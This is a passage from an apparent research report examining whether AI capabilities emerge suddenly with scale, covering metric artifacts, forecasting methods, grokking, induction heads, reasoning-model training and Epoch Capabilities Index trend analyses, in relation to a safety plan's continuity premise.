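### Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests

The formula pⁿ does not explain jumps on multiple-choice tests, where the model only has to pick an option. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions from twelve multiple-choice benchmarks across five model families.

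A model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a question. To score it on a multiple-choice question, researchers divide the probability of the correct answer by the total for the listed options. The model is marked correct if that answer has the largest share. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of the questions. After the division, the correlation was that high for only about 40%. Converting the shares into right or wrong lowered the figure again.

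Multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict because it also depends on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose a question has four options and the model gives the correct one 40%. If it splits the remaining 60% evenly, each wrong option gets 20% and the model is right. If it puts the whole 60% on one wrong option, the model is wrong, although the correct answer's probability hasn't changed. A forecaster therefore has to predict the most likely wrong option on each question as well as the correct answer's probability. Averaging over many questions does not cancel the effect, because moving probability between wrong options changes the score only where one of them competes with the correct answer for the highest probability.

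This finding weakens one of the remedies from 2023. LaMDA's jumps had disappeared when its answers were graded with the Brier score, but that score also depends on the wrong options. In the later study, using it restored almost none of the lost correlation with compute, so a score can rise without a visible jump and still be hard to predict.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Some jumps remain when the metric is changed. Berti and colleagues list several tasks on which scores rose sharply even with partial credit, including naming chemical elements and translating French into English. The translation example is doubtful because it uses BLEU, a score based on the runs of one to four words that a translation shares with a reference text. A translation with no matching four-word run gets zero. In simulations by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, small changes in the error rate produced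 sharp rises in BLEU scores.

Sudden gains are harder to attribute to the choice of metric when they appear in the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point in this probability on MMLU. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes sharp gains in the probability of the correct token, both during training and across model sizes.

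Chance may account for some of these gains. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and colleagues (2026), who trained 200 to 250 small models at each size, with different random seeds, on tasks such as counting. Near the size at which the ability appeared, the models split into one group that succeeded and another that failed. The share that succeeded grew smoothly with size. In a related test on MMLU questions, the split remained under a continuous score. A laboratory usually trains one model of a given size, so it sees one success or failure rather than the smooth average.

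Other evidence suggests that jumps can disappear without a change of metric. Sun and Wang (2025), also summarised by Berti and colleagues, analysed ordinary benchmark scores for two sets of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569. On all twelve benchmarks, they found no sharp transition as model size increased. But the models also differ in training data and methods, so mixing them could hide a sharp jump within one model family.

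In a recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some but not all reported cases of emergence. Another review, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), holds that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity of task scores without eliminating it.

### Which score matters

Even if every jump disappeared under some smoother metric, the pass-or-fail score might still be the one that matters, because harm and usefulness often depend on the whole task succeeding. A program with one wrong character may not run. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which equals 9724. A model that answers 2724 is one edit away from the correct answer, but its sum is wrong by 7,000. In the table above, a model that gets 80% of its tokens right succeeds at the task about one time in ten, and one that gets 99% right succeeds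 about nine times in ten, so for anyone who needs the whole answer, the ability arrived between those two models.

Partial credit sometimes reflects real value. A programmer can repair code that is nearly right, and a skilled attacker can use an incomplete plan. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo accept that the best metric depends on what people want from the model.

A second objection is that a smooth metric can give advance warning of a jump only if researchers chose it beforehand. After seeing a jump, they can re-score almost any task, and with enough candidate metrics they will often find one that rises smoothly.

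In Google DeepMind's plan, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that for general capabilities they often care about the nonlinear score in the end, and that it is unclear whether the smooth score can predict it. They also write that a focus on smooth metrics may be hindsight bias, since people may identify these metrics only after an ability has emerged on the natural one. Many tasks, such as writing working code, have no straightforward smooth metric. Staged release, which the plan uses to discover unexpected abilities, also depends on whether the model is useful, and usefulness follows the nonlinear score.

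Given these concessions, the argument that sudden gains are artifacts of the metric does little to support the continuity premise. The plan's limit on the size of a jump applies to reliability, which is measured by passing or failing, so a smooth fall in token errors cannot show that jumps stay within the limit. Better support comes from how rarely an ordinary score has gone from chance to above 90% in one round of scaling. That evidence holds whether or not sudden gains come from the choice of metric.

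### Smooth is not the same as predictable

The artifact argument could still help a laboratory find something to measure before the pass-or-fail score changes. This requires that some underlying quantity improves smoothly, that the laboratory knows in advance which quantity to track, and that the quantity predicts the outcome that matters. The evidence is strongest for smooth improvement, at least on arithmetic.

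It is harder to know what to track in a long cyberattack than in a sum, where digits are an obvious thing to count. Researchers have also looked inside models for changes that come before a new ability. Barez and colleagues report that in nearly all demonstrations of such changes, the researchers studied a finished model, identified a revealing quantity and then looked for it in saved copies from earlier in training.

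A smooth measure can also predict the final outcome poorly. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, and a forecaster expects the next model to get each step right between 98% and 99.5% of the time. That range is narrow, but the chance of completing the task is anywhere from 13% to 61%.

A more basic problem is that a continuous score can fail to rank weak models correctly. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (November 2026) studied models that solved almost none of the problems on AIME, a mathematics competition, or Humanity's Last Exam. They established the true order of seven models on each benchmark from at least a thousand attempts per problem. They then ranked the same models by a continuous score, the probability each gave to a worked solution. Agreement between the two rankings was 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0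 is chance. The models were nearly equal in ability, which made the test hard, but an early warning would have to work on models this weak.

### Forecasts from finer measurements

Some researchers keep the pass-or-fail score but measure it more finely. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, object that a smooth alternative metric does not explain a sudden rise in the score people care about. Their method, PassUntil, has a model attempt each problem up to about 100,000 times, stopping after one or two successes. A model that needs 50,000 attempts for one success has an estimated success rate of 0.002%, which an ordinary test would record as zero.

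With these small numbers, Hu and colleagues could fit a curve to models that seemed unable to do a task. They assumed that a score S depends on model size N as

S = e^(−c·N^(−α))

where c and α are constants for the task. They trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion weights and predicted the scores of one with 2.4 billion. On a set of programming problems they predicted 5.987%, and the model scored 5.990%. On Emoji Movie, a task usually described as emergent, they predicted 0.31% and the result was 0.26%.

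The forecasts show that an ability that seems absent can exist at a very low level and grow in a regular way. But because even the largest model failed at more than nine in ten programming attempts, they do not show that the method can predict when a model becomes reliable. The method also does not work on multiple-choice tests, where lucky guesses obscure the small differences it is meant to detect.

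Hu and colleagues tested eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. Five of them did not follow the formula, and performance on these grew faster and faster relative to the curve. Hu and colleagues call this accelerated emergence and regard it as hard to predict. They also prove that a chain of steps cannot cause it if each step follows the formula, because the hardest step increasingly limits overall performance. Their explanation is that a model may contain several mechanisms for a task, and a better one takes over as models grow. This fits the data, but they call their test of it superficial. If the explanation is correct, a curve fitted to small models could seriously underestimate how well large ones perform.

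Van Adrichem and colleagues instead make the problems easier. They give a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of each token, and vary the amount of help. Models that fail without help then score above zero. Accuracy rises smoothly with the amount of help, and extra help has much the same effect as making the model larger. The researchers fit one curve to both the amount of help and model size, and use it to forecast how a larger model would score without help.

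They tested this on a series of models trained for scaling research. They used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to forecast the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³, and came within three percentage points of the true 25.9%. A standard forecast from the same models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, their method had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard forecast.

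These are the best results so far for forecasting an ability that small models appear to lack, and they concern the ordinary score. But the forecasts were retrospective, because the larger models already existed. The main results also leave out cases in which no model ever scored above zero without help, so they are little help in judging how often the method would wrongly predict that an ability would appear. The method was also sensitive to chance. With only one training run at each model size, its average error on GSM8K rose from 3.3 points to 10.2.

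The method needs a correct worked solution to every problem. For longer tasks, van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish, but they have not tried this on safety tests. For a dangerous task, a laboratory would first need a successful attempt by a person or a stronger model.

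## Controlled experiments on how abilities are learned

Benchmark curves compare finished models that often differ in several ways at once, so they cannot establish whether learning itself is sudden. Some researchers have therefore trained their own models, changing one thing at a time and testing throughout training. Most of these models are small, but the experiments can separate causes that are confounded in published scores.

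### A tipping point in pretraining loss

The MMLU tipping point mentioned earlier comes from such an experiment. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on twelve benchmarks, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

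Models of different sizes scored about the same when their loss was equal. Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start as the loss fell. Scores on the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the GSM8K mathematics problems, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K) stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb.

The slope changed suddenly, but scores then rose gradually as loss fell below 2.2, rather than leaping from chance to 90%. The result makes forecasting difficult because the earlier copies showed no sign of progress, but the rise stays within the plan's limit on the size of a jump.

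The tipping points on MMLU and C-Eval do not depend on right-or-wrong scoring. Du and colleagues saw the Brier score start to improve earlier, but no model did better than 0.75 before its loss reached the threshold, and a model can get 0.75 by giving each of four options a 25% chance.

The four benchmarks that share this threshold are two kinds of test, each in two languages, so they are weaker evidence of a broad jump than they seem. The 2.2 figure also applies only to this mixture of text and this way of dividing it into tokens, so another developer could not use it as a warning level. Models with matching loss can also differ dramatically in what they can do, as two did in work by Elhady and colleagues (2025) that Berti and colleagues cite.

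### The same model trained many times

A random seed is a number that sets the random parts of training, such as a model's starting weights and the order of its data. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) is the study mentioned earlier, in which models that differed only in their seed split into a successful cluster and a failed one. In one experiment, small models learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

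As model size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high. Over the same range, the share of models scoring above 20% rose gradually, and so did the average score of those models.

Suppose, for example, that a laboratory trains one model of each size. Successful models score 90% and failed ones 5%, and the chance of success is 20% at one size and 80% at the next. The average score over many models would rise from 22% to 73%, but the laboratory would have a 64% chance of seeing a jump from 5% to 90%, a 32% chance of seeing no change, and a 4% chance of seeing the ability disappear.

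Models with a single layer never succeeded at the longer sums, however wide they were, and highly successful models appeared abruptly once the networks had three layers. So there was a minimum size, but it was well below the size at which most models succeeded. The clusters also remained when models were scored on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with two public Qwen2.5 models. They reset each model's last attention layer and output layer to random values, then trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each model and mixture. When MMLU questions made up 10% of the text, the runs of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it did not give valid answers, and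 the other scored 25% or more. The runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model all scored around or above chance.

The two groups differed mainly in their ability to answer in the multiple-choice format, so a sudden rise on an exam covering 57 subjects can come from one narrow skill. This probably doesn't fully explain the threshold at 2.2, because scores on RACE, a reading test with much the same format, rose from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the two tests show different patterns because their questions differ in difficulty.

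Even when the odds that a model acquires an ability change smoothly, the jump in the one model a laboratory trains is just as abrupt. The odds would give useful warning only if the laboratory could estimate them, which takes many training runs. A test showing that one model lacks the ability is also less reassuring, because another model of the same size, perhaps a competitor's, could still acquire it.

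### Sudden learning inside a network

One of the best-documented sudden changes inside language models happens early in pretraining. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied 34 transformers. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use in predicting the next one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head makes "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears.

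The team measured in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve with earlier text in the same passage. They subtracted the average loss on the 500th token of a passage from the average loss on the 50th. The difference was below 0.15 nats (the unit of loss) until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion it was about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. At that level, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

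Induction heads formed in the same window. The change produced a visible bump in the overall loss curve, where the effect of learning arithmetic would be far too small to see. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a similar pattern in a simpler task. The network first guessed between the two labels in its context, and then its loss suddenly fell to nearly zero as induction heads formed.

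Olsson and colleagues also tested whether the heads caused the improvement. An induction head normally needs attention heads in two layers, and models with one layer never showed the change. When they altered the design so that one layer was enough, one-layer models improved too, and deeper ones improved earlier than before. Switching off induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all in-context learning. The researchers did not run that test on their largest models, so the evidence for those is mostly correlational.

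Context makes nearly any text easier to predict, so this is the closest these experiments come to a sudden gain in a general ability. Most of the gain took place over one doubling of the training data. But it came at about the same point for models of many sizes, and only 1% to 2% of the way through training for large ones, so a laboratory comparing one finished model with the next would never see it.

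Grokking is a sudden gain in a network that seems to have stopped learning. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of operations such as division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. One network trained on half of the table got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 training steps. It showed very little progress on the other half until 100,000 steps and needed almost a million to master it.

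Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a similar network adds numbers modulo 113. The network represents each number as a rotation around a circle and adds the angles, using five frequencies. The researchers measured how much it relied on those frequencies throughout training. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised its training examples. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the rotation method but still did poorly on new sums. Its results on new sums then improved abruptly as it shed what it had memorised.

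The visible jump was thus the last stage of a gradual process. It would still have surprised an observer, because the measures depend on knowing which frequencies the finished network uses, and Nanda and colleagues could not predict when the jump would come.

Grokking also depends heavily on the set-up. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it in tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in arithmetic tasks. Barez and colleagues explain that the size of the starting weights controls whether it occurs. Large language models differ from these small networks because they usually have not memorised their training text as a whole, though they may have fully learned some patterns in it. Still, grokking can occur outside artificial puzzles. According to Berti and colleagues, Abramov and colleagues (2025) produced it in multi-step reasoning about real-world facts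 by adding more facts to the training data.

### Many small jumps under a smooth curve

If single abilities can arrive suddenly, something has to explain why the pretraining loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge consists of separate units, or quanta, each of which the model has either learned or not. Models learn the most frequently useful units first. The share of text on which the k-th unit helps follows a power law:

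p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

The constant α sets how quickly usefulness declines. If every unit lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it helps, the loss left to remove after n units is roughly proportional to n^(−α), which is a smooth curve.

If α = 1 and the model fails on any text that needs a unit it lacks, it fails on 5.8% of text after learning 10 units, 3.0% after 20, 1.5% after 40 and 0.8% after 80. Learning the 41st unit lowers the failure rate from 1.50% to 1.46%, a change too small to notice. But on a test made up only of problems that need that unit, the score would go from 0% to 100%.

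Michaud and colleagues trained small networks on 500 artificial subtasks, some of which appeared far more often than others. The networks learned each subtask abruptly, but their average loss fell smoothly.

The theory fits language models less closely. In Pythia, a family of public models, the loss on some tokens dropped at one particular model size, but the loss on most tokens fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most predictions draw on many units. They concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation, and say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete units. They also sorted 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions into groups that seemed to use the same skill. The group sizes declined with an exponent of −1.24, compared with a predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so this agreement is weak support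 for the theory. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) adds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly loss falls with further training steps.

If the theory is roughly right, a smooth loss curve can't be used to predict when a model will gain a rare but dangerous skill. A forecaster would have to estimate how often the skill helps predict the training text. The smoothness depends on the units being independent. Michaud and colleagues think some units may build on others, in which case learning one unit could allow a model to learn many others at once.

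A change in the training data can also set off a sudden gain. In experiments that Berti and colleagues summarise, Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into web text. Below a certain share of biographies, the model memorised almost none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited capacity, which it uses where it reduces the loss most. A developer could therefore trigger a jump by changing the mixture, without using more compute.

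### Fine-tuning smaller models to see ahead

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and that more examples move the starting point further. They described the shift with a formula:

E(D) = k · (log D)^a + C

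E is the pretraining loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, a and C are constants fitted to the data. The researchers fine-tuned saved copies of a model with 3 billion weights that did little or no better than chance when only prompted. They then used the formula to estimate E for the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, and checked the estimate against models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

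The estimates were within 0.1 nats of the true starting point on all four benchmarks. Snell and colleagues left out the later copies to measure how far ahead the method worked. The last column converts the results into time, using the fourfold yearly growth in compute that Shah and colleagues cite.

| Benchmark | Extra compute at which the ability appeared | Equivalent notice |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times | 13 months |
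| GSM8K | 3.9 times | 12 months |
| CoLA (judging grammar) | 2.3 times | 7 months |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times | 6 months |

A team that needs nine months to build a safeguard would have had enough notice for two of the four. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 extended much further, but it did not cover abilities that the smaller models lacked.

The method predicts when improvement begins but not how steep it will be. Snell and colleagues also tried it on APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which Meta's Llama 2 models scored at most 0.16%. They predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion weights (range 250 to 500 billion), but no Llama 2 model is large enough to test this. They warn that fine-tuning may work less well for AI agents, which must combine many skills. That is a serious gap for a safety team, because the plan's most worrying harms involve long, complex tasks.

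### Whether emergence is in-context learning

Lu and colleagues, whose work Berti and colleagues describe, argue that apparent emergent abilities come from in-context learning. They tested four model families on 22 tasks. Without worked examples in the prompt, models not trained to follow instructions did little better than guessing on all but two tasks, one that relied on memory and one that relied on grammar.

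Models trained to follow instructions can often solve tasks without worked examples. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) describes 1,000 experiments by Lu and colleagues, in which the tasks that these models solved without examples overlapped heavily with those that other models solved with examples. The overlap suggests a common mechanism, and Lu and colleagues' explanation is that in-context learning becomes more powerful as models grow, until it is strong enough for a given task. *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares models with and without instruction training and concludes that scale makes models better at drawing on patterns in their training data.

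This argument explains a jump differently, but the jump remains. A model that can suddenly write working malware is just as dangerous if in-context learning is the reason. A sudden improvement in in-context learning would also improve many abilities at once, because they share it. Olsson and colleagues' measure of in-context learning cannot rule this out, because it stays at about 0.4 nats across model sizes even though larger models learn far more tasks from examples.

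Lu and colleagues also conclude that instruction training does not produce genuine reasoning. Berti and colleagues question how far this conclusion applies to later systems such as OpenAI's o3, which scored 87.7% on a test of PhD-level science questions.

### From small networks to frontier models

Controlled experiments can show that sudden learning happens and sometimes what causes it. They provide much less evidence about how often it happens in frontier models or how many abilities it affects at once. A network that learns one kind of arithmetic has no other abilities, so experiments on it cannot test the plan's argument that a model's weaker skills limit the effect of a sudden gain.

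The experiment by Du and colleagues comes closest to frontier conditions. Their largest model took about 5 × 10²³ operations to train, by the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, which is roughly one and a half times as many as GPT-3. They caution that larger models may not have further tipping points. Scores on ordinary benchmarks climbed gradually after the threshold, which favours the continuity premise. But the experiment covers only pretraining, so it cannot show whether reinforcement learning, which developers now use to train models to reason, produces the same kind of gains.

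## The step from reasoning training

Pretraining teaches a model to imitate text. Reinforcement learning trains it on the results of its own attempts, and since 2024 developers have used this method to make reasoning models, which work through long intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. These models are a serious candidate for a jump in general capability because they came from a change in training method, not just more pretraining.

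### How the training works

The training needs problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known answer or programming tasks with automatic tests. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the simplest version, which starts from a base model, one that has been through pretraining and nothing else. Each round has four steps:

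1. The model writes several complete attempts at a problem, each with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. A program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The trainer subtracts the average reward for that problem from the reward of each attempt.
4. The trainer adjusts the weights so that the text of above-average attempts becomes more likely and the text of below-average attempts less likely.

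Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, mostly used 16 attempts per problem. If four of them are right, the average reward is 0.25, so each right attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. The training makes a habit such as double-checking more common if it leads to right answers more often, even though nobody shows the model how to reason.

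When all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will have at least one success in only 1.6% of groups of 16, compared with 56% for a model that solves it once in twenty. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on problems that the base model already solves sometimes. Smooth progress could produce a sudden gain if pretraining slowly raises the success rate of base models until reinforcement learning has enough successes to work with.

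### Scores before and after

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, publishes scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME competition. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 6%. In September 2024 o1-preview scored 31% and o1-mini 47%, and in December the full o1 reached 73%.

Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek allow a cleaner comparison, because the reasoning model R1 and the ordinary model V3 came from the same pretraining run. V3 came out on 26 December 2024 and scored 16%. R1 followed on 20 January 2025 and scored 53%.

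The gain was much smaller on harder problems. On the main part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, GPT-4o solved none and o1 solved 9%.

Some of the improvement comes from the extra computation that a reasoning model uses for each answer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 58% on the mock AIME with a large reasoning allowance and 22% without extended reasoning.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

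Scores on one mathematics test cannot show whether general capability jumped. Researchers need a measure that covers many kinds of task and still registers improvement after models reach 100% on older tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI currently builds from 41 benchmarks, is an attempt at such a measure.

The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Google DeepMind paid for the work, and Rohin Shah, the lead author of its safety plan, is one of the paper's authors. The paper models the score of model m on benchmark b as

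score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model scores 50%. The constant α_b sets how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Fitting these values to all the known scores at once puts two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link their tests. The fit doesn't use release dates or compute, so it doesn't force progress to look smooth.

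Epoch AI sets the resulting scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Other quantities need not increase linearly with the score. When the index was launched, for example, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon. The research organisation METR defines this as the length of task, measured by how long it takes human workers, that the model can complete half the time.

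Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, disputes even the theoretical claim, arguing that the distances on the index come from the choice of the curve σ. With the usual curve, a model gains one unit when it improves from 27% to 50% on a benchmark, and two when it improves from 50% to 88%. A different S-shaped curve could fit the same scores about as well and give different distances. Lewis compares the index to IQ, where nobody can say whether the step from 85 to 100 is the same amount of intelligence as the step from 130 to 145. On this view, the ECI is a fair guide to which of two models is better, but not to how much better. A bend in the ECI could then be a property of the scale.

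### Eight curves and four measures

The most careful test for a change of pace is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It examines four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, which tests how well models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure: a single straight line, two independent lines (one for reasoning models and one for all others), a line with at most one bend, and five curves that steepen over time. Those five range from a line with a slight logarithmic upturn to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

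A flexible curve can fit old data well and still predict badly, so the researchers tested each curve on data it had not seen. They fitted it to the early results, measured its errors on later ones, then added one more result to the early set and repeated. They compared the curves mainly by their error over the following six months. Their main conclusions held across four ways of preparing the data, such as using only the major numbered releases.

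Across the three measures that showed strong evidence of acceleration, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Reasoning models had a one-off rise in performance, and their line was then about two to three times as steep. But several of the steepening curves also did well on individual measures. The study therefore provides strong evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence that it did so in a single step.

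WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line fit its results best. Epoch AI suggests that this is because the test allows only five attempts at working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

The other measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such checks. It also warns against attributing the whole speedup to reasoning training, because developers started using more computation at answer time during the same few months.

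Lewis suggests instead that changes in the mix of benchmarks could have tilted the ECI towards what reasoning models do best. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. METR's measure also combines easier and harder sets of tasks, so its trend might bend for a similar reason. WeirdML, a single benchmark that separates models less sharply, shows no bend. Lewis calls the evidence for this explanation far from conclusive.

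R1's score on a fixed set of mathematics problems rose from 16% to 53%, and the mix of benchmarks cannot explain that rise. Lewis's objection applies more strongly to the claim that general capability rose by a similar amount.

### A break in April or a step in September

Epoch AI analysed models released up to December 2025 and found that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before 8 April 2024 and by about 15 points a year afterwards. In a later analysis, with data from September 2026, it divided the models by type and found a rise of 6 points a year for ordinary models and 14 for reasoning models.

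The April date counts against the idea that reasoning training caused the acceleration, since o1-preview did not appear until 12 September. Even the 90% range for the date of the break ends on 19 August. Ho and colleagues also placed a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast after it. However, their method produced false alarms in 38% of simulations that contained no acceleration.

Epoch AI's fitting method may explain the early date. It requires the two lines to meet, so it cannot show a step. If scores step upwards and then rise faster, a bent line fits them best when the bend comes before the step. When the separate lines from the later analysis are extended backwards, they cross in early February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. A bend in April is therefore compatible with a step in September.

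But ordinary models may also have started improving faster. In the later analysis, their best score rose only 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in less than 11 months, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, which could account for some of the contrast. If the speed-up is real, fitting a single straight line to ordinary models understates how fast they were improving in late 2024 and overstates the step to reasoning models.

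### The step in months

The later analysis gives weekly values for both trend lines, so the step can be converted into months ahead of trend. When the first reasoning models appeared, their fitted line was at 137.3 and the line for ordinary models was at 132.6. This 4.7-point gap equals about nine months of progress at the older pace of 6.4 points a year, or about seven months at the 8.3 points a year given in the earlier analysis.

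The leads of individual models vary more:

| Model | Release date | ECI | Ordinary-model trend | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 | 132.6 | 6 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 136.6 | 132.6 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 134.9 | 9 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | 134.3 | 16 |

Leads of six to eight months were not far outside the usual scatter. GPT-4 was six months ahead of the same line, and Claude 3 Opus, released in February 2024, was five months behind it. In mid-September 2024, Epoch AI's 90% range for the next leading ordinary model reached about 137.8, so o1-preview and o1-mini could have passed for good ordinary models on their scores alone. The full o1, released three months later, scored well above the range.

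Lewis's objection applies to these conversions because they rely on distances along the index. Comparing only the models' rankings avoids the problem. GPT-4.5 was the first ordinary model to score higher than o1-mini, and it came out five and a half months later. The initial step was therefore probably worth between five and nine months of progress.

The steeper slope soon mattered more than the step. By September 2025, extrapolating the old line would have left a forecaster almost two years behind the reasoning-model trend, though in practice a forecaster would have redrawn the line long before then. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling of pace within two to three months if all models sped up, but their method produced enough false alarms that a detection would need other evidence to support it.

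### What the gain cost in computation

The continuity premise concerns inputs, so a lead measured in months does not settle whether reasoning training was a jump. DeepSeek's models allow a rough check. Epoch AI estimates that training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations for V3 and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for R1, about 18% more, and R1 scores 6.6 points higher on the ECI.

Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much a model improves when a developer repeats the same recipe with more compute. Their average estimate implies that 18% more compute should have added about 0.7 points, and that a gain of 6.6 points should have taken about five times V3's compute. Depending on the Llama generation, that multiple ranges from four to ten. Each ECI score is uncertain by a few points, but the mismatch is large. R1 was a jump relative to training compute alone. It is harder to say whether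 it was a jump relative to all the inputs, because outsiders do not know how much research effort went into it.

Khatri and colleagues studied how performance depends on the compute spent on reinforcement learning itself. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one hour of work by one AI chip, and fitted the success rate R on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

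C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the model approaches. The model has made half of its total gain when C reaches C_mid, and B sets how steep the rise is. In the largest experiment, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-weight model. Over the next 50,000, the success rate closely followed the curve's prediction.

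This is good evidence that a single training run progresses smoothly, but the curve can be steep. With B at about 2, as in the recipe that Khatri and colleagues recommend, a ninefold increase in compute takes a model from 10% to 90% of its total gain. They report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor o3. A developer that scales up this fast could get most of the total gain between one model and the next.

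At first, even large increases in reinforcement-learning compute added little to total training compute. R1-Zero, an early version of R1, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. From that level, a tenfold increase adds only about a third to the total. An ability that rises smoothly with reinforcement-learning compute can therefore appear to jump when plotted against total compute.

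Developers can scale up reinforcement learning with little added total compute only while it uses much less compute than pretraining. Epoch AI notes that a slide from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 implied that the model's training already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. But the reasoning-model trend continued at the same pace until at least June 2026, so this temporary advantage probably doesn't fully explain its steeper slope.

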